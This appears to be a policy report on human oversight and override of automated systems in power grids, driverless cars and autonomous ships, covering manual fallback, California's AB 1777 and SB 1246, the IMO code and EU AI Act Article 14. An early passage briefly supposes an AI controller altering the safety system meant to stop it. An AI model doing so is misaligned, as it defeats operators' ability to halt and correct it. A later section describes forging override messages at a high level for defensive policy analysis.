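The plant was protected partly by its design, which shut it down when the controllers detected something wrong, and partly by the intruders' mistakes. Software that was harder to detect might have stayed in place until the plant needed its safety system, because a disabled safety system can look the same as a working one during normal operation.

The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and in locked cabinets, and controlling the physical keys that allow changes to them. Requiring someone to turn a key on site makes it harder to change these systems remotely. These measures would also prevent an AI controller from altering the safety system meant to stop it.

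### What manual operation requires

After an attack or a computer failure, the usual fallback is to run the plant by hand. The number of staff needed depends on how many places they have to visit. Suppose 30 substations lose remote control and each takes a crew one hour, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in three hours, but three crews would take ten hours. If the batteries that work the breakers last eight hours, the three crews would reach the last six substations after the batteries had run out.

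Crews also need a local handle or button on each breaker or valve, and a gauge that shows its state without the network. An attack can damage equipment beyond repair, so E-ISAC advises utilities to work out how many spare devices they need and to arrange help from other companies. Crews must be able to talk to each other, which is difficult if the same event has cut power to the phone network.

A company can lose each of these without deciding to give up manual operation. It may cut its field crews because remote switching does their work on ordinary days, or replace an old gauge with a sensor that reports only over the network. The company saves money immediately but doesn't notice what it has lost until somebody tries to run the plant by hand.

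Skills fade in the same way. CISA lists the loss of manual skills as a risk of relying on AI, the problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. Practice helps, but a company that holds drills may practise less than it appears to. If a plant has five shift teams and runs by hand for one shift a year, each team gets a turn every five years. If one worker in ten leaves each year, about four in ten of those who took part will have left before their team's next turn. Having each team run the plant by hand once a year would take five times as much practice time, but no team would go more than a year without practice.

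FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, and their routine work had never included a major disturbance.

### When switching off the controller is unsafe

A stop button suits a machine that is safe when it stands still, but when an AI system that runs part of a working plant is stopped, something else has to take over its job.

The 2003 blackout is a real case, though the system involved was conventional software. After FirstEnergy's operators realised that their alarms had failed, they discussed a full restart with the IT staff. They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and, until the restart finished, they would have lost even the measurements that the faulty system still showed. FirstEnergy and the software's supplier later concluded that only a full restart would have fixed the alarms.

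An AI controller can become unsafe to switch off because it does its job well. Suppose a conventional controller keeps a cooling system 6 degrees below its temperature limit, and an AI controller saves electricity by keeping it only 2 degrees below. If cooling stops, the temperature rises by half a degree a minute. Staff would have 12 minutes to start a replacement after switching off the conventional controller, but only 4 minutes after switching off the AI. If starting the replacement takes 10 minutes, they cannot switch off the AI safely, even though it would shut down immediately when ordered to.

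Designers can prevent this as runtime assurance does, by letting the AI run the plant only in states from which the backup could still take over. In the example, the AI would have to stay at least 5 degrees below the limit, plus a margin for error, which would lose most of the saving. While the backup is idle, it also has to keep track of the plant, or it may start from old settings and open a valve suddenly.

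An AI service can shut off when its internet connection fails, even if nobody chose to turn it off. CISA therefore advises plant owners to ask suppliers whether a product can run on site without continuous internet access, and to specify when staff can disable its AI features. It also wants every process that uses AI to have a way back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to switch.

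### How well tested the recommendations are

The 2025 guidance is voluntary. Its main example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, is fictional, and the guidance cites no trials of its recommendations in working plants. However, the incidents above or tests in other fields support some of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An alarm system should report its own failure | A detailed reconstruction of the 2003 blackout |
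| Operators should cut off some customers early to save a grid | Computer modelling of the same event |
| Utilities should be able to operate equipment by hand | Three Ukrainian companies restored power this way |
| Safety systems should be on a separate network | The 2017 attack, at a single plant |
| Conventional control should take over when AI leaves set limits | Tests of runtime assurance on aircraft and laboratory machines |
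| Staff should keep practising manual operation | Bainbridge's reasoning and the 2003 operators' lack of training, but no measure of how much practice is enough |
| Language models should not make safety decisions | Judgement, based on their known errors |
| A person should approve important AI actions | Judgement, with some contrary evidence from experiments on supervisors |

The last recommendation is central to the guidance, which advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also claims that human involvement keeps operators trained for emergencies. This is doubtful if operators only approve the AI's recommendations, because clicking "accept" 50 times a day doesn't give them practice in running the plant without those recommendations.

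### Matching oversight to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen go further than the agencies by proposing which of their four oversight modes suits each sector. For robots that inspect power equipment, they recommend that a person either watch and be able to interrupt, or approve important actions beforehand. In a large outage, they say people should set the goals and limits. For hospital robots, their default is prior approval. They expect many systems to switch between modes or use several at once, depending on the risk, the time available and the operator's workload.

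Sharma and Pursiainen base their proposal on argument and earlier literature, without an experiment. Its weak point is the switch between modes. They want people to take more responsibility in a crisis, but they also point out that stress and too much information make people's judgement worse. They recommend simulator training and exercises to address this, which is sensible, but they do not test it.

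The right mode can also change within minutes for the same action. Sharma and Pursiainen assign the prevention of cascading electrical failures to full automation, because people are too slow. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, a person had time to approve cutting off customers around Cleveland until about 3:41. After 4:06, the failure was spreading too fast for human approval. A system that always required approval would have been useless by then, but a fully automatic one might have cut off customers earlier in the afternoon because of a false reading. A grid operator could combine the two approaches by having software recommend the cut while there is time to check it, and make the cut by itself only when separate sensors all indicate that the grid is about to fail.

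## Laws that require a human override

Sharma and Pursiainen can only recommend how much control people should keep over a machine, but some governments now set legal requirements. California has detailed rules for driverless vehicles, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) has a code for ships, and the European Union's AI Act covers some of the software in power and water systems.

### California's first rules: AB 1777 and the 2026 regulations

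California's governor signed AB 1777 on 27 September 2024. Its author wanted emergency crews to have better ways of communicating with companies that run driverless cars, according to Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting's *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (2024). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the companies' permits, wrote the law's duties into the regulations it adopted in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies them to Level 4 and 5 vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Since 1 July 2026, a company applying to deploy such vehicles has had to certify that:

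- its staff answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds whenever a vehicle is on a public road;
- an official standing near a vehicle can reach its staff within 30 seconds through a voice device;
- its staff can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
- it tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message;
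- police and firefighters can use the vehicle's manual override, if it has one, and receive training in how to do so.

The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction. According to the California DMV's summary, vehicles already inside the area must leave, but the regulations set no deadline for this. Suppose a dispatcher closes an area one mile across with a car at its centre. If the company takes the full two minutes and the car then drives out at 15 miles per hour, it leaves four minutes after the message. The whole episode in Austin, where a Waymo blocked an ambulance, lasted less than three minutes.

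An earlier draft of the California DMV's rule kept an area closed to self-driving cars until the agency that had closed it sent a second message. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that this would take up dispatchers' time. The DMV then changed the rule to match the statute, as its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains. Officials now set a duration at the start and extend it if they need to. This saves work when an emergency ends on time, but if a busy dispatcher forgets to extend the closure, the cars may return before the emergency is over.

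Legislators also dropped a useful requirement for a signal showing whether a car was disabled, in contact with a remote worker or following an official's direction. The August 2024 draft in LegiScan's *AB 1777* (2024) required the signal to work from at least 50 feet away. SFMTA later regretted that the DMV had also cut a rule on showing a car's status on the outside. Without such a signal, a firefighter who has just phoned the company cannot tell by looking whether the car is about to move.

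Since July, police officers who see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The regulations attach no fine to the notice, but the DMV can respond by demanding sensor data and video, and it can restrict the company's permit.

The power to restrict a permit is also new. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke one, and it had acted against only two manufacturers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. It can now order such a cut or limit when, where and on what types of road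 a company operates. In November it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on city streets.

### SB 1246: what the legislature kept

AB 1777 gave emergency crews someone to call, but it did not require companies to send anyone. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of California's cities that this could leave local crews to deal with stranded cars alone. The governor signed a second law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

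Earlier versions of SB 1246 were stricter. One set a minimum ratio of remote workers to driverless taxis. Another, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, required technicians to reach the scene within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, said first responders would have a contact on site within ten minutes. SB 1246 as enacted contains none of these provisions and does not require every vehicle to have a manual override.

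The enacted law requires a company to dispatch a technician immediately when a vehicle is obstructing traffic or an emergency official asks for help. The DMV must adopt guidelines on how soon the technician should arrive. If a shared fault stops a large part of a fleet, the company must immediately tell local authorities the location and condition of the affected vehicles. The company must also confirm receipt of a geofencing message within two minutes.

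Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. In the findings that open the law, the legislature also calls for people who give vehicles "remote input" to be in the country, because of delays on the link. But the binding section covers only remote drivers, so Waymo's advisers in the Philippines could keep their jobs, provided they do not steer or brake the cars. Delay matters much less for advice to a stationary car.

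Cities and counties will be able to sue for civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician or report a fleetwide failure. They will also be able to sue for up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. The phone and geofencing duties carry neither penalty, so the DMV will still have to enforce them through permits.

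Some serious delays might escape the larger penalty. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into and move a driverless car stranded near a grass fire at Redwood City, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. That delay is right at the threshold, and the time would be counted only from when the officer asked for a technician.

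The penalties are also small for a large company. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times. If each call had been about one car that stayed in the way for more than 30 minutes, the obstruction penalties would have totaled at most $310,000. At an assumed $20 a ride, Waymo's fleet earned that much in about a quarter of a day in early 2026. Losing access to freeways probably costs the company far more, so the DMV's power to restrict permits is likely the stronger deterrent.

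### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO's code, included in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), sets goals and leaves national authorities to decide whether a ship meets them. It has no deadlines in seconds or minutes. Under the code, crew and remote operators should be able to "intervene and/or override the system, if required", and every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene.

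The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO plans to gather experience with it and adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. The code is for cargo ships, but the resolution also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous vessels under 500 gross tonnage. That could include survey boats as small as X18, which sank after the collision at an English wind farm.

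The code's fallback rules cover a lost connection. Each ship has an operational envelope, the set of conditions in which it can operate safely, including where it has a connection. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as holding its position. The designers must also define how the ship enters and leaves that state, and this must be testable.

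For example, a ship that loses one of its two satellite links might still be inside its envelope and could continue. If it lost the second, it would enter its fallback state and notify any crew on board. If it then lost engine power and could no longer hold its position, the company would have to activate a contingency plan. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state at all times. In this case, anchoring could be a second one if the water were shallow enough.

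These rules are hard to reconcile with another part of the code, under which the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions. A remote operator who has lost the link to the ship cannot take over. If the ship has no crew, the fallback state has to keep it safe until the link returns, so the fallback state matters more than the operator's formal authority.

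Under the code, people should also have "ample time" to understand a situation before they take control. For the Dutch river vessels described earlier, this was an estimated three minutes or more. Because the phrase is general, a small ferry and a 300-metre ship can have different limits, but two governments can also approve different limits for the same ship. Trials before 2030 could provide figures for the binding version.

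### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

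In infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in running road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. One example in the Act's preamble is a system that monitors water pressure. Software that only forecasts electricity demand for a trading desk would probably fall outside the category. Driverless cars, trains and ships are also largely outside Article 14, because the EU regulates them through separate laws on vehicles, railways and marine equipment.

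The words "safe state" matter for machines that cannot safely stop at once. The AI controller in the earlier cooling system example shut down when ordered but left too little time to start its replacement. A stop button on that controller would arguably not satisfy Article 14 unless the AI also left enough time for the replacement to take over.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Companies can provide training and clear displays, but a legal requirement cannot ensure that a person stays alert during a quiet night shift.

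Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 applied to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. Either way, there has been little time to see how the article works in a control room. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

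The table compares the three sets of rules using the six steps of an override.

| Step | California | IMO code | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Company monitors each vehicle continuously | Ship reports when it enters a fallback state | Overseer can detect malfunctions |
| Someone decides | Emergency officials can give orders | A human master is responsible | Overseer can disregard or reverse the output |
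| That person reaches a control | Staff answer within 30 seconds | Master has the means to intervene | Stop button or similar procedure |
| The command arrives | Redundant network; instruction to the fleet within two minutes | Plans cover a minimum level of connectivity | No specific rule |
| The machine accepts it | Staff can immobilise or move the vehicle | Software allows people to override it | System can be interrupted |
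| The machine responds in time | No deadline for leaving an area | Time frame that "minimizes risk" | Halt in a safe state |

California is most precise about the third step, probably because long waits on the phone were what emergency crews complained about.

### When the phone network is down

A company can answer every call within 30 seconds and still be unable to stop a car. If a power cut disables the mobile masts in one district, a dispatcher elsewhere can still reach the company by landline, but the company's staff cannot send commands to the cars in that district. A firefighter standing next to one of those cars cannot phone the company, and the car's voice device probably uses the same masts.

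The DMV's regulations also require a company to certify that it uses a redundant communications network and to describe what its vehicles do if the link fails or deteriorates. But a second network adds little if its masts lose power in the same blackout and their batteries run down within the same few hours.

From 2028, SB 1246 will require companies to secure enough network capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they plan for. This should help when a network is congested, but not when it has failed. The law also requires remote staff to respond immediately to every request, except when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control has cut off the car. The exception is reasonable, because no company can send a message over a failed network. But it also means that the duty lapses if an earthquake takes down the network, when many cars could need help at once.

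Some overrides would still work during an outage. For example, opening a door keeps a stationary Waymo from moving. Technicians can also travel to stranded cars, and SB 1246 requires companies to send them even during an outage, though a court may take the outage into account when it sets a penalty. If 200 cars stop and 20 technicians each spend 15 minutes per car, including travel, the last car will wait two and a half hours. The DMV will have to consider in its guidelines whether a company has enough technicians for several incidents at once.

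Rules about what the vehicle does by itself are more useful in an outage than rules about answering calls. The Chinese national standard drafted after the Wuhan stoppage, for example, requires a car to make a controlled stop if its link fails. An inspector could test this by disconnecting a car's antennas on a closed road.

California has no such test, but its regulations cover where the car stops in more detail. A company must describe how a vehicle can come to a controlled stop if its driving system fails, including by moving a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable". A standard that combined such a test with California's rule would require inspectors to cut the link in several places and record where the car stopped.

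### Checking whether companies comply

These laws do not show whether companies comply with them. A company's certification is slightly better evidence, because the DMV can suspend a permit for false information. But the April regulations require companies to certify that they meet the 30-second limit for answering calls, not to report their answering times, so the certification does not show how long callers wait.

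Companies must report immobilisations every quarter, including how long each one lasted and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency crew. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, a stop in an active lane counts as an immobilisation only if somebody then has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on site or remotely. A taxi that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while it waits for advice, then drives off by itself, does not count. Many of the 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's blackout may have ended this way, so the official figures could greatly understate a similar event.

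SB 1246 should improve the records. Companies will have to send the DMV quarterly data on technicians' response times and on how they handled officials' requests, and the DMV will publish summary statistics for each company. But the law does not specifically mention the time taken to answer the phone.

The DMV could measure how quickly companies answer calls by making test calls itself. If a company answered each of 59 randomly timed calls within 30 seconds, the DMV could be 95% confident that the company answers at least 95% of ordinary calls in that time. To learn how quickly the company answers during emergencies, the DMV would have to make many calls at once, without warning, on a busy evening.

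### Objections from industry

Companies that run driverless vehicles opposed SB 1246, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, made a similar case in April 2026 in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, arguing that the bill would impose rigid mandates just as the DMV was finishing regulations after consulting the public on them three times.

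Staffing ratios are the clearest example of a rigid mandate. The right number of staff depends on how often the cars need help, which changes with the software and the weather. The 2023 guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport nevertheless call for at least one remote safety worker for every three fully driverless taxis. A ratio is easy to check and stops a company from cutting staff to save money, but it can leave workers idle on an ordinary day and still provide too few in a blackout.

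SB 1246 instead ties network capacity to the company's own hazard analysis and requires enough staff to respond to every request immediately. This avoids setting an arbitrary number, but a company whose analysis considers only small outages will secure too little capacity, so the DMV needs to check the analysis. A regulator will also have to decide how long a wait the law allows, because no team of limited size can guarantee an immediate response to every request.

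Another objection is that state rules may conflict with federal law. The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and a state cannot set a different standard for something they already cover. States traditionally license drivers and control traffic, and the legislature stated in SB 1246 that it was using these powers, presumably with a legal challenge in mind.

Rules about answering phones and sending technicians fit that description well. A law that required a steering wheel or a particular switch would be easier to challenge, because it would regulate how manufacturers build vehicles. Dropping the requirement for override hardware therefore made the bill legally safer, though perhaps less useful to a police officer without a phone signal.

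The change was also a response to manufacturers whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Under SB 1246, remote staff must be able to put such a vehicle in neutral so that officials can move it, move it as officials direct, or switch it off and keep it stationary. If that does not get the vehicle out of the way, the company must send a technician or a tow truck. The DMV may not allow companies to deploy vehicles that do not comply.

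These vehicles can therefore meet the law only while their link works. If it fails, an official has no steering wheel to use and nobody to release the brakes. Putting a vehicle in neutral can also be dangerous in a hilly city. On a 10% slope, gravity pulls a 2.5-tonne vehicle downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 250 kilograms, more than one or two people can safely hold.

### Overrides as a target for attackers

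Anyone who can imitate an official can misuse an override. AB 1777 allows officials to send a geofencing message by any commonly available method and to describe the area with just a street address. This helps dispatchers act quickly, but it could also make it easy to send a false message by telephone. Such a message could clear taxis from around a hospital or from a rival company's best district. A stolen login that could halt a whole fleet would be much worse, because cars might stop in fast lanes all over a city. Intruders misused the working controls of Ukraine's power grid in a similar way in 2015.

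The DMV's regulations require companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against intrusions and "false vehicle control commands". The IMO's code also calls for measures against unauthorised access to ships and their control centres. Neither text shows how well a particular vehicle or ship would resist an attack.

Security checks take time, and there may not be enough of it in an emergency. AB 1777 lets companies do some of the work in advance. An agency that wants to use geofencing first notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to explain how to send messages. The agency and the company could use that time to exchange passwords and agree on a number to call back. A 20-second call to the dispatch centre would still leave 100 seconds to instruct the fleet.

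SB 1246's acknowledgement could also expose a forged message if the company sends it to the agency's registered contact rather than to the message's sender. Companies could reserve the strictest checks for the most dangerous commands. One verified officer might be enough to hold a single stationary car, while a citywide stop could require two people to authorize it and the cars to pull over before stopping.

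### Overrides in the hands of officials

A genuine official can also misuse an override. Police could declare an emergency around a peaceful protest and send away the driverless taxis that people need to get there or leave. AB 1777 defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event that calls for immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. The law also requires officials to base the length of a closure on a reasonable assessment. But the company has only two minutes to instruct its fleet, so any serious challenge has to come afterwards.

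An official who can control a single car may also be able to detain or move someone inside it. AB 1777 requires remote staff to be able to move a car as an official directs. It does not specify when they should refuse, for example if an officer without a warrant wants a passenger brought to a police station. In the United States, a traffic stop legally detains the passengers as well as the driver, so remotely stopping an occupied taxi probably needs similar justification. A human taxi driver might question an officer's order, but a remote worker with a 30-second target and no view of the officer has less opportunity to do so.

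Later review is the main protection against this kind of abuse, and it requires records. SB 1246 makes companies keep records of their responses to officials' requests, but the public will see only summary statistics. Those could show that one police department closes far more areas than its neighbours, but not whether it had good reason. An independent reviewer would need the time, place, duration and stated purpose of each order, and the name of the official who gave it. Publishing those details after a delay of, say, 30 days would let people contest a closure without revealing where emergency crews are while they are working.
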